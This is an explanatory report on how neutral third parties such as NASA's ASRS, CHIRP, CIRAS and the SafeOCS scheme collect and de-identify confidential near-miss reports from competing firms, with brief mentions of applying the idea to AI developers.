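# Neutral third parties for confidential near-miss reporting among competitors

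## What a neutral steward does and why competitors need one

A neutral steward is an independent party that holds confidential safety reports from competing firms and releases only information that nobody can trace back to those firms. Most of these reports concern near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation, rail, shipping and offshore oil all have stewards of some kind. The best known is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Wei and Heim (2025) report in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that several writers on AI governance want something similar for companies that build general-purpose AI, but they doubt that the aviation model would carry over easily.

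### TWA Flight 514

The American scheme grew out of the crash of Trans World Airlines Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). (CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain.) Strong crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National Airport, so the crew diverted to Dulles. The controller cleared the flight for its approach to runway 12 while it was still 44 nautical miles out, without an altitude restriction. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a nearby segment of the approach, but decided that it did not apply to him. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet, some 25 nautical miles short of the airport, killing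 all 92 people aboard.

About six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. They realised only after landing that they had been at 1,800 feet some 25 nautical miles from the airport's radio beacon. They told their employer, which had started a programme that January that let pilots report anonymously and without fear of punishment from the company. *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System* (Finlayson and Ims, 1983), a study for the US nuclear regulator, identifies the airline as United Airlines.

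According to the accident report, the airline contacted the Dulles tower as well as telling its own pilots. In the usual retelling, including NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it told its own pilots but had no way of telling anyone else's. The tower belonged to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. The airline's representative left believing that controllers would in future give the clearance closer in, at about 30 nautical miles, and would watch flights on radar when they had time. The airline also went over the approach with several of its own pilots, who all read the chart correctly. It concluded that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA, and it sent its crews a notice, which TWA's pilots never got, that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

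It is hard to say whether this would have saved them. TWA had seen the general problem years before, and in July 1970 it wrote to the FAA that the ambiguity was potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December and cancelled the caution the following June. But in 1974 TWA did not know that a competent crew had already got it wrong with this runway and this chart. Half an hour before the crash, a pilot with a similar clearance had asked the controller for the minimum safe altitude and received it, so a crew with some reason to be wary could avoid the mistake.

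United had one report, tried the chart on its own pilots, and was reassured, so fear does not explain what it did either. A body with reports from several airlines might have seen a pattern that United could not. Fear did matter elsewhere. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept unsafe conditions from the FAA and the airlines because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system that gave immunity to the person reporting.

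### Four terms

The October descent is a near miss by the definition in Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps*. The paper reviewed reporting schemes in other industries and defined a near miss for hospitals as an event that could have had adverse consequences but did not, and that differed from a real accident only in its outcome. Some writers on hospital safety use "near miss" only for an error that somebody caught, and "no-harm event" for one where only luck prevented harm. They would call the October descent a no-harm event, but the lesson for the next crew is the same.

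A report is *confidential* if the steward knows who wrote it but does not reveal the name, and *anonymous* if not even the steward knows. A pilot who leaves NASA her telephone number, for example, reports confidentially. CIRAS's *Why we take confidential reports—not anonymous—and what the difference is* explains to the British transport workers who use that service that analysts can ask follow-up questions and pass back the company's answer only if the report is confidential. Barach and Small see a use for anonymity in a scheme's early days, before reporters have reason to trust it.

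*De-identification* means removing or blurring the details that would show which person or firm a report concerns. For example, "United, Dulles, runway 12, October" might become "a large airline, an approach over high ground, autumn". This also makes the warning much less useful to the next crew bound for Dulles, because it no longer names the airport or the runway.

*Aggregation* means combining many firms' reports into totals, rates or common patterns. An invented example is "five airlines sent in fourteen reports this year of crews who descended too early after an approach clearance". The argument for aggregation is that the importance of a single report can be hard to judge in isolation. William Reynard, then director of the ASRS, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that its staff admit they cannot tell which reports are trivial, because a report that looks trivial alone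 may point to a real problem when combined with others.

### Why firms keep quiet

According to Finlayson and Ims, American pilots before 1975 knew a great deal about hazards that nobody had written down. Fear of exposure, discipline and legal liability, for both individuals and companies, kept this knowledge as "pilot lore".

A firm that reports a near miss takes several risks. The regulator may penalise it for what the report admits, a plaintiff may use the report in court, newspapers may publish it, and customers may leave. Barach and Small list litigation, cost, bad publicity and lost revenue among the things that hold organisations back from reporting. They add that some organisations do not want to know about their problems, and others are sure that outsiders could not understand them. Rivals could also use an admitted close call in a sales pitch, or learn from it what the firm is working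 on and where it is stuck. Wei and Heim suspect that competition discourages reporting among AI developers, who are already reluctant to share data about their models and training.

Even a firm that has nothing to fear from reporting a near miss has little to gain, because it has already learned from the incident. Reporting takes work that mainly benefits its competitors, and the firm can learn from their reports whether or not it contributes its own. So all the firms might be safer if everyone reported, but each might still do better by staying silent. A steward can make reporting less risky by removing the firm's name, but a scheme also needs to give firms a reason to report, such as a waiver of penalties or useful feedback.

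Competitors' incentives sometimes favor reporting. Barach and Small write that after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators' fear of what a single catastrophe would do to all of them outweighed their objections to near-miss reporting. But this incentive depends on the public holding the whole industry responsible for one firm's disaster.

Reporting directly to the regulator worked poorly when the FAA tried it. In the late 1960s the agency asked for reports of near midair collisions, and pilots mostly ignored it because they did not believe its promise of immunity. It tried again in May 1975, five months after the TWA crash. After six months that programme had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, and the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient. NASA then took over the job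 and received 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation, according to Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center.

This is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new recipient. AOPA also credits the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, with insisting on very strong immunity for people who reported, so some of the jump may be due to the better terms.

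The FAA had another problem besides penalties. The NTSB found that the agency had known for several years that its terminology caused confusion but had not acted in time. A pilot who reported the October descent to the FAA would partly have been complaining about the FAA itself. Wei and Heim note that regulators in general may avoid asking for reports that could reflect badly on them. They also find that few schemes manage to pursue both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters people from submitting the reports that learning depends on.

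A competitor cannot fine a company for a near miss, but it has a commercial reason to remember which company had it. Some competitors do share incidents directly. Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, a post on an aviation consultancy's blog, cites the UK Flight Safety Committee, which began in 1959 with nine members and has grown to around 100. Its airlines share details of incidents under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Everyone in the room still knows who said it, which may be acceptable to airlines that have met for decades but seems a lot to ask of firms with no such history.

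Finlayson and Ims therefore advised the nuclear regulator to have any scheme of its own run by a party outside both the regulator and the industry. Barach and Small also list independent collection and analysis among the factors that make schemes succeed. Their evidence is a literature review plus interviews with experts and with directors of reporting systems, who may judge their own systems leniently.

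A neutral steward can have interests of its own. The FAA helped pay for NASA's work, and NASA wanted the reports for its research on human error. But NASA could serve as a neutral steward because it had no power to discipline pilots and did not compete with airlines.

### What happens to a report

The order of the steps matters, which is easiest to see in ASRS. Finlayson and Ims described its routine in 1983, and Reynard's account from about twelve years later largely agrees with theirs.

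1. Intake. The report arrives on a form with the sender's name on a strip at the top. A lawyer who knows aviation reads it first. Accounts of crimes go to the Department of Justice and accounts of accidents to the NTSB, in both cases with the name still attached. The lawyer also picks out anything urgent, but does not look for breaches of aviation rules.
2. Follow-up questions. An analyst who knows the work, often a retired pilot or controller, telephones the reporter if something is missing or unclear. This has to come before the next step, because afterwards nobody at the steward knows whom to call.
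3. Removal of identities. The analyst sends the strip back to the reporter, who can use it as proof of having reported. The names of people and companies come out of the text, as do aircraft names and numbers, and neutral substitutes go in. Hence the promise in NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* that identities will stay "confidential, and ultimately, anonymous".
4. Analysis. The analyst codes the circumstances that contributed to the event and also those that rescued it, in other words why it ended as an incident and not as an accident. A second analyst checks the result. The codes make it possible to search thousands of reports for the same combination.
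5. Release. Urgent hazards become alerts to whoever can look into them. The rest feeds a newsletter, research studies and answers to database queries. Reynard thinks the scheme depends on this step, because most people would stop reporting if they saw nothing come of it.
6. Disposal of the original. ASRS destroys the paper and keeps a word-for-word transcript of the narrative without its identifying details.

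If the steward destroys the names as the last step, no thief can steal them and no court can obtain them from the steward, but the steward also can't go back to the reporter if a second case two years later makes the first one interesting. Where the law protects the steward's files well enough, it may be better to keep the originals under lock.

A steward working in this way does not investigate accidents as the NTSB does, by examining wreckage, hearing witnesses and naming a probable cause. ASRS analysts may check a report only with the person who sent it. Their alerts concern *alleged* hazards, and someone else has to find out whether those hazards are real.

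A neutral steward is also not a whistleblower line, which exists so that someone can stop a named wrongdoer. A steward that deletes names is poorly suited to that purpose, and its reporters tend to admit their own mistakes more than they accuse others. Reynard found admitted human error in more than 70 percent of ASRS reports.

The AI Incident Database, which is public, takes submissions from anyone and publishes a curated selection. Wei and Heim observe that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that public incident databases often lack the information needed for safety learning. A steward is useful because it can collect material that firms would never submit to such a database.

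### Four designs

Stewards differ most in what information they collect. The first design collects reports from individuals, as ASRS does with pilots, controllers and mechanics. These people know why they acted as they did, which no instrument records, but they see only their own part of the operation and report only what they noticed.

In the second design, the company itself files the report, roughly as in SafeOCS, a US scheme for offshore oil and gas. A company can add engineering detail that no single worker has, and it can have its lawyers read the draft before filing.

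A third kind of steward searches for signs of trouble in the routine operating records that firms supply, so nobody has to write a report. ASIAS, which the non-profit MITRE runs for American aviation, does this with airlines' flight data. Such a search could have found the October descent even if the crew had never realised their mistake, because the aircraft's recorder would show it at 1,800 feet in the wrong place.

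The fourth design, the information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), prioritizes speed. An ISAC is a member body through which firms in one sector exchange security warnings. It tries to alert members to a threat seen at one firm while the others can still act on it, which leaves less time to check the report or disguise its source. This approach might have served the crews flying into Dulles in the autumn of 1974 better, because they had six weeks and a careful study of approach clearances would probably have taken longer.

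## Taking reports from individual workers: ASRS, CHIRP and CIRAS

Three long-running schemes take their reports from individual workers. NASA's ASRS serves American aviation. In Britain, CHIRP (the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme) serves aviation and shipping, and CIRAS (the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis Service) serves the railways and some other transport. All three are confidential. An American pilot who reports to ASRS may also escape a penalty, while CHIRP and CIRAS take the reporter's problem to the company and come back with an answer.

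### A report's passage through ASRS

Suppose a first officer enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot, and the aircraft climbs 400 feet too high before the captain notices. She can report this online or on a postage-free paper form. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own forms, according to *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA's current circular on the scheme. Each form has an identity strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA estimates that a form takes about half an hour to fill in.

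Airlines now forward most ASRS reports from their internal reporting schemes. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them, or 85 percent, while 18,660 would come through the website and 240 on paper. Most ASRS reporters have therefore already told their employer's safety programme what happened. In one common arrangement, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA agree that pilots who report to the company get limited immunity. NASA has pointed out that people may not be fully frank in company schemes, and that companies may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad. ASRS received about 400 reports a month at the start and now usually receives more than 10,000, but much of that growth probably consists of reports that airlines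 would have collected anyway.

Two analysts now read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly retired pilots, controllers and mechanics, with some pilots who still fly, and NASA bars them from still working for the FAA or an airline. They are not NASA employees. In 2018, according to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, the staff were 28 full- and part-time employees of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, and student pilots from San Jose State University helped with the first reading. The contract costs about $3 million a year, almost all of it for labour.

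Twenty-eight people cannot study a hundred thousand reports closely. Every report gets a broad category, but the analysts choose which ones to code in full, and in 2018 only about 7 percent of reports reached the public database. If the captain also reports the altitude mistake, ASRS combines the two accounts into one record. But the first officer's report will probably be counted and not studied further unless an analyst notices something unusual about the event.

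An analyst who wants to know more can telephone the reporter. She might have written only that she set the wrong altitude, then explain on the phone that a controller had changed the clearance twice in a minute. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law journal comment, gives the only figures for these callbacks. Around 1979 the analysts wanted to call about 16 percent of reporters and reached about 70 percent of those, so roughly one report in nine led to a conversation.

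NASA then stamps the strip with the date and time and returns it to the first officer. It keeps no copy, so it could not later confirm from its own files that she had filed a report. In the narrative, NASA replaces the name of her airport with "ZZZ". When the scheme began, the pilots' and controllers' associations insisted that the database leave out the make and model of aircraft as well as the names of airlines. NASA's briefing lists a recent search for reports about a wing-slat fault on the Boeing 737, so it has since relaxed the rule on make and model. Including the aircraft type makes the database much more useful for finding equipment faults, and naming the 737 does little to identify a reporter because so many crews fly it.

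Fully coded reports go into the ASRS database, which anyone can search. A monthly bulletin, CALLBACK, also prints excerpts from some of them, along with lessons. NASA says it is read more than 1.5 million times a year.

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could fix, ASRS soon alerts whoever is responsible. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. One alert in 2023 concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standard but that it would repaint and enlarge the "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. In another case, the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled pilots. The FAA had approved the plant, but after an ASRS alert the matter reached the state's energy commission, and the plant's operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

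ASRS could not have ordered either change, because it has no authority to correct anything.

### The penalty waiver

The first officer may have another reason to report. The FAA could learn of her mistake from a controller, and it may then investigate and formally find that she broke the rules. But under the FAA circular it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate if she meets four conditions:

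1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that discloses a lack of qualification or competency. (That section lets the FAA re-examine certificate holders.)
3. No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that she violated the aviation statute or its regulations in the five years before the event.
4. She proves that she completed a written report and delivered or mailed it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she became aware of it or should have.

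Pilots used to have ten days from the event to file a report. According to AOPA, an inspector often called several weeks after a flight, and a pilot who had noticed nothing wrong until then was too late to file. Many FAA officials made allowances for this, and a 2011 revision of the circular made their practice written policy.

The waiver, which pilots call the "get-out-of-jail-free card", is limited. The finding of a violation stays on her record, so if she makes another mistake within five years she will fail the third condition. The policy mentions suspension but not revocation, the permanent loss of a certificate. It does not bind her employer, and it excludes air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme. It also covers only the person named on the strip. Gilbert (2007), in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*, mentions pilots who wrote that they were reporting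 for themselves and the first officer, with his permission. This does not protect the first officer, who has to file his own report.

Under a separate federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA does not keep those reports confidential, so a pilot who has had an accident should not write to ASRS about it. Otherwise the regulation protects everyone who reports, even someone who files after a month or has a bad record. The waiver has a weaker legal basis, since the circular states that it does not have the force of law. The FAA can narrow the waiver by revising its own policy, as it did in 1979.

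### Why the FAA chose NASA, and the fight of 1979

The FAA's own reporting programme of 1975 received no reports in its first six months, even though it also promised immunity. The FAA printed on the form that it would not take disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. When NASA took over as intermediary the following year, pilots did report, under a rather similar waiver that also had a five-day limit. This makes it harder to attribute the difference to better terms alone.

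Eisenbraun traces pilots' distrust of the FAA partly to the agency's earlier study of near midair collisions. People who had contributed to that study believed that the FAA had kept the data from them and had manipulated or omitted some of it. So even apart from any fear of punishment, pilots doubted that the FAA would use their reports honestly. NASA's Ames Research Center already had scientists working on human error. Before the launch, the FAA won the support of the main associations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners, whose representatives sat on a committee that advised NASA. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, thinks it also mattered that the founding documents named NASA specifically, rather than any third party, as the recipient of reports.

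The original waiver was much broader than today's. If anyone reported an incident on time, the FAA waived discipline for everybody involved in it. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and if it missed that deadline, the waiver applied anyway. The idea was that people would describe an event more fully if doing so did not expose their colleagues to discipline.

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116. He complained that at least one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought that little would be lost if the scheme collapsed, because the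 FAA already knew about most of the reported problems.

Congressman John Burton, who opposed Bond, wrote that about 28 percent of the halted cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA in time, and another 40 percent because of weaknesses in the FAA's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers looked at about 3,300 FAA queries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. The waiver did not apply in 21 of those, but the FAA's staff apparently did not know this and dropped the cases. Burton and the managers had reasons to defend the scheme, as Bond had to attack it, but their figures suggest that most of the damage to enforcement came from how the FAA handled its part of the waiver.

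The two sides compromised. The waiver remained, but it now covers only the person who reports, and she has to prove that she did. The FAA can continue its investigation and record a violation, and anyone with a previous violation cannot receive the waiver. In return, the ban on using the reports themselves became a regulation.

Pilots' groups had warned that people would stop reporting if the waiver were removed. ASRS received a little over 5,000 reports a year before the compromise and 106,087 in 2023, so narrowing the waiver evidently did not ruin the scheme. But the reports forwarded by airlines make the two figures hard to compare, and ASRS has never operated without a waiver. According to AOPA, about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so people clearly have reasons to report besides the waiver.

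### CHIRP

NASA lists CHIRP, which started in 1982, among the foreign schemes that follow the ASRS model. The Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine ran it at first, and an independent charitable trust took over in 1996. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, pays for the aviation programme but does not learn who the reporters are. The trust added a maritime programme in 2003, and maritime charities and companies such as ship insurers provide most of its funding.

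A CHIRP report begins much like an ASRS one, with a form and then a conversation with someone who knows the work. CHIRP then asks the reporter whether it may approach the company, the regulator or both, and what it may tell them. ASRS mostly looks for hazards that concern the whole system, and it seldom has reason to discuss one pilot's report with her airline.

Suppose a ship's officer reports that the crew routinely falsify their hours of rest because they cannot keep the schedule otherwise. With his consent, CHIRP can write to the company that manages the ship, describe the problem without naming him, and ask what the company intends to do. CHIRP then passes on the answer. If he refuses, perhaps because he is still aboard, CHIRP will not approach the company, but it may still be able to publish a disguised version of the report as a lesson for other ships.

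Advisory boards with members from operators, unions, regulators and professional bodies discuss the reports and suggest what to do about them. Board members may know how a dozen other companies handle the same problem, which a small staff could hardly find out on its own. But a board member may be the reporter's manager or work for a competitor, so the staff must remove identities before the board sees anything. The boards' comments appear with the disguised reports in CHIRP's FEEDBACK newsletters. CHIRP deletes the reporter's personal details after it closes the case. It needs them for longer than ASRS does because it has to pass the company's answer back to the reporter.

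### CIRAS

CIRAS began in 1996, when psychologists at Strathclyde University in Glasgow set up a confidential scheme for the train operator ScotRail. Other rail companies joined over the next few years. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. After the crash the government pressed for a national scheme, and CIRAS spread to the whole main railway in 2000.

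CIRAS would probably not have prevented that crash. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years, and the companies knew this but failed to respond adequately. A confidential scheme is most useful when workers know something that managers do not, or when managers know it but can ignore the one employee who keeps raising it.

Today CIRAS is a subsidiary of RSSB, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, which the rail industry set up in 2003 after the public inquiry into Ladbroke Grove. Members, which now include bus and tram operators and firms that maintain the track, pay a subscription that depends on their size. The companies that CIRAS writes to therefore also fund it. This helps CIRAS reach them, because each member appoints someone to deal with its letters, but a steward funded this way may also hesitate to annoy its larger members. CHIRP faces a similar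 difficulty when a report criticises the CAA, on which it depends.

CIRAS centres on getting a written reply from the company. A track worker might call to say that the lighting at an access point is too poor for crews to see the steps. CIRAS interviews him, writes up the concern without his name, and checks the wording with him. It then sends the report to the company, which investigates and replies. CIRAS checks whether the reply addresses his concern, and may go back to the company if it doesn't, before sending him the reply. If the lesson would help other members, CIRAS also publishes a version that identifies nobody.

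### What replaces the waiver

Neither British scheme can promise a reporter immunity. If a regulator or an employer learns of a mistake another way, a letter from CHIRP or CIRAS will not stop a penalty. British law does protect people who file the aviation occurrence reports it requires, with exceptions for conduct such as gross negligence, but that protection is separate from CHIRP.

CHIRP and CIRAS let workers raise a problem without being identified, and get an answer. For the track worker this matters more than a waiver, because he has not broken any rule and is more worried about his manager than about the regulator. CIRAS can do very little for a train driver who has just passed a red signal, because the signalling system has recorded it and his employer already knows. One would therefore expect the British schemes to receive more reports about bad equipment, rosters and procedures,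 and fewer about the reporter's own mistakes, which make up most of what ASRS receives.

American railways have tried to combine the two. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for the Federal Railroad Administration. Workers can take part only if their railroad has an agreement with the scheme, which according to NASA protects them from discipline by their employer as well as from government penalties. The scheme is small. NASA expected about 4,000 rail reports a year and put the contract cost at about $3 million for each of its two programmes, or around $750 per report for C3RS and $24 for ASRS. ASRS does no more than sort most of the reports it receives, so the difference doesn't mean that it is thirty times as efficient.

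### How these schemes go wrong

Removing a reporter's name may not hide who they are in a small workplace. If CIRAS writes to a company about the night shift at a depot where four people work nights, the manager knows the report probably came from one of those four. He may be able to identify the person if one of them recently complained to him about the same problem. This is quite likely, since many people try their own manager first. Ships can pose the same difficulty, as a cargo ship may have a crew of about twenty, with only two or three in the engine room at a given hour.

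To protect the reporter's identity, the steward can describe the place more vaguely, wait a few months, or raise the matter with several companies at once. Each of these makes it harder for the company to find and fix the fault. The reporter knows better than the steward who else could have noticed the problem, which is a good reason to let him check the wording. ASRS can protect reporters more easily because an alert about a runway marking, for example, goes to the airport, and hundreds of crews could have sent the report.

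A second problem is that people send in grievances. CHIRP and CIRAS both turn away disputes over pay and industrial relations, but these can be hard to separate from safety concerns. A driver who reports that a new roster leaves him too tired to work safely may also want it withdrawn because he hates it, and his union may be negotiating over it at the same time. The company will be tempted to treat the report as a bargaining move. But if the steward refuses everything that looks like a grievance, it will miss many reports of fatigue. It seems better to ask for particulars, such as the hours worked and what went wrong on which shift, and to disregard the motive.

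ASRS gets a different kind of self-interested report. The pilots Bond complained about in 1979 filed reports to protect themselves. Those reports could still be accurate and useful, but the number of them is a poor measure of how dangerous flying is.

The third problem is that a company can reply and do nothing. The first quarterly summary of ASRS's work, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counts replies to 108 of the first 130 alert bulletins, but a reply can just as easily explain why nothing needs to change. Los Angeles airport could have replied only that its markings met the standard. In another case from 2023, at Charlotte, the reply blamed a ramp controller for giving a crew the wrong taxi instructions and promised that the airport would work with its controllers. That may well be right, but ASRS does not investigate, so it cannot take the matter further.

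CHIRP and CIRAS cannot inspect a depot or fine a company either. They can question a company's weak answer and, with the reporter's consent, take the matter to the regulator. They can still contact the reporter, so if a company writes that it has repaired broken lights, the track worker who reported them can check.

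## Taking reports from companies under statistical secrecy: SafeOCS

SafeOCS collects reports of near misses and equipment failures from companies that produce oil and gas in American federal waters, known as the Outer Continental Shelf. A company can share its whole incident database, while a worker reporting to CIRAS can describe only what he saw. The company also has more to lose, because a regulator or a plaintiff could use that database to build a case against it. SafeOCS tries to remove this risk by treating the reports as confidential statistics. The offshore safety regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), funds SafeOCS, but the reports go to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which belongs to a different department and is not allowed to show BSEE what any individual company sent.

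### Why BSEE pays a statistical agency

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. The national commission on the disaster recommended in 2011 that the Interior Department collect more data on offshore incidents and near misses. BSEE, part of that department, requires companies to report fires, injuries and other serious incidents, but many near misses are not serious enough to require a report.

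BSEE and BTS agreed in August 2013 to set up a confidential reporting scheme. According to BSEE's fact sheet *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017), the scheme lets the industry avoid "the legal and commercial obstacles that prevent sharing of safety data". Workers could already report unsafe conditions to BSEE anonymously, but BSEE could not have offered this scheme itself because it is subject to the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public access to government records. BTS made this point in its 2015 supporting statement to the White House budget office. BTS could promise more secrecy under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002 (CIPSEA). It had also worked on close-call reporting for railways and the Washington metro. Like NASA in aviation, it has no power to penalise the companies whose reports it reads.

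SafeOCS was open to reports from both individual workers and companies when BSEE announced its launch in May 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Chief Says Most-Serious Offshore Incidents Declining* (2015). In October 2016 the two agencies added equipment failures, which new federal rules required operators to report. (The operator is the company in charge of a well or platform, not the contractors it hires.) The third part, the voluntary Industry Safety Data (ISD) program, grew out of an April 2016 meeting of 62 people from 47 companies. Nine companies then helped BTS design a pilot and gave it their internal records of accidents and near misses.

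### What CIPSEA promises

For a company that sends data to SafeOCS, the law works as follows.

1. The company receives a pledge. It signs an agreement with BTS that sets out which data it will send and what rights it keeps over them. Anyone who uploads a file must first read and accept BTS's Pledge of Confidentiality.
2. BTS may use the data only for statistics, which means describing groups of events or companies without identifying any of them. Any other use of identifiable data needs the consent of whoever submitted them.
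3. BSEE may not use a submitted report to enforce its rules, or the raw data to write new ones. It can use the published totals like anyone else.
4. The reports are exempt from FOIA requests, and nobody can obtain them from BTS by subpoena.
5. Only BTS and the people it has designated as its agents may see the raw reports. In *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program*, a set of slides for the industry, Collia and Pittman (2018) promised that BSEE would not even get advance copies of the public reports.
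6. If BTS or one of its agents releases identifiable data, that is a felony. According to BTS, the culprit can face five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

The penalties also apply to people from the industry who help with the analysis, because BTS makes them its agents. An oil company's engineer who revealed a rival's name from SafeOCS data could go to prison, whereas an airline manager who repeats a rival's story with the name attached after a UK Flight Safety Committee meeting has broken the Chatham House Rule.

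Because Congress passed CIPSEA, BSEE also cannot weaken it on its own, the way the FAA could weaken its penalty waiver. With this protection, BTS can safely keep companies' names on file, while ASRS does not keep its reporters' names. A company can therefore compare its own record with the industry's totals years later.

BTS could still let more people see the raw reports. Its *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data Reporting* is an entry in a federal catalogue through which outside researchers can apply to use confidential data. BTS would impose security requirements on anyone it approved, and CIPSEA would still limit them to statistical work. But a company that remembers the promise in the 2018 slides that only BTS would have access may be surprised to find its data listed for outside researchers.

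### From company files to public totals

BTS decided at the start not to make companies reformat their data, so they can send their files as they are, even when two companies record the same event differently. If a shackle falls from a crane and lands beside a worker on a drilling rig, the operator's database might record a near miss involving a dropped object. The drilling contractor might record a lifting incident, with the date in another format and no cause.

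BTS analysts and independent industry experts look for records that describe the same event and combine them. Then they fit each event into common categories with the help of a codebook. For the shackle, they would record:

- that the event had no consequences;
- that it concerned personal safety;
- what harm it could have done, if either company had noted this;
- what kind of rig it happened on and what the crew was doing;
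- any causes that the companies had found, chosen from a list of 18.

Fifteen of the causes came from the Center for Offshore Safety, an industry body. The pilot group added leadership, human factors and human performance.

A review team, which includes company representatives, then studies the combined data for trends. The representatives work in secure rooms at BTS and may see only totals and their own company's records. A disclosure board checks that the draft does not identify anyone, even indirectly, for instance through a total that covers only one firm, and BTS makes the final decision.

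In the pilot the review team also served as the disclosure board, so representatives of the nine companies both interpreted the data and judged whether the report revealed too much. BTS's report on the pilot, *Industry Safety Data Program for the Oil and Gas Industry* (2019), promised that the two bodies would have separate members in future. The companies could also comment on the draft before publication, but BSEE could not. Getting the data at all required concessions like this, but a company could use its comments to soften an embarrassing finding as well as to correct a wrong one.

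The nine companies sent just over 130,000 records for the years 2014 to 2017. After BTS excluded records from outside the Gulf of Mexico and merged duplicates, 9,668 events apparently remained. BTS then dropped 656 events on land and 381 unrelated to work (such as colds, bad backs from gardening and falls from bunk beds), leaving 8,631.

Only about 1,760 of these, or one in five, had no consequences. BTS justifies the scheme partly by the "safety triangle", the idea that there are many minor events and near misses for every serious accident. If this is right, near misses should have far outnumbered the events that did harm. The companies evidently recorded, or at least submitted, harmful events much more completely than near misses. Several kept their workers' safety observations in separate databases and did not send those to BTS. Two companies supplied a large share of the events, so the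 totals may mostly reflect those companies' operations and recording habits.

### How many companies joined

BSEE measures participation by the participating operators' share of oil production. Its director, Scott Angelle, wrote in the foreword to the pilot report that this share had risen from 4 percent to more than 80 percent by late 2019, after BSEE had urged companies to join. In July 2018, BSEE held a recruiting session in its regional office in New Orleans. ISD is voluntary, but a company may hesitate to turn down an invitation from the agency that inspects its platforms.

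Twenty-two companies had committed to take part by May 2022, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023), a chapter of a study of offshore safety since Deepwater Horizon. Sixteen were operators that together produced about 92 percent of the Gulf's oil and gas in 2020 and 87 percent in 2021. BTS opened a public dashboard of events from 2018 to 2020 in February 2022.

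These percentages probably make the coverage look better than it is. A company that commits to sharing data may not send complete data. Contractors also account for more than 85 percent of offshore work hours, but only six of the 22 companies were not operators. An operator's database will include many of its contractors' accidents, but a contractor may well keep some of its close calls from the operator.

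The National Academies also point out that ISD lacked a measure of exposure, such as hours worked. A rise in dropped objects from one year to the next could mean that crews had become careless, that they did more lifting, or that another company had joined. So the ISD data could show which kinds of events were common, but not whether the industry was getting safer.

No change in equipment or practice seems to have been traced publicly to an ISD finding. This may be partly because companies don't advertise such changes, but the scheme's design also makes changes less likely. When ASRS sent its alert about the markings at Los Angeles, the airport had to decide what to reply, whereas a table of common causes in the Gulf of Mexico isn't addressed to anyone. The tables also come out late, with the pilot project's figures for 2014 published in 2019. If a report describes an immediate danger, however,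 BTS can ask the reporter for permission to warn the platform, or send out a warning that identifies nobody.

### The two mandatory streams

Companies in ISD report voluntarily. SafeOCS also receives two kinds of equipment-failure reports that BSEE regulations require. One covers well-control equipment, mainly blowout preventers, which are assemblies of valves that crews use to seal a well in an emergency. The other covers the safety valves on producing wells.

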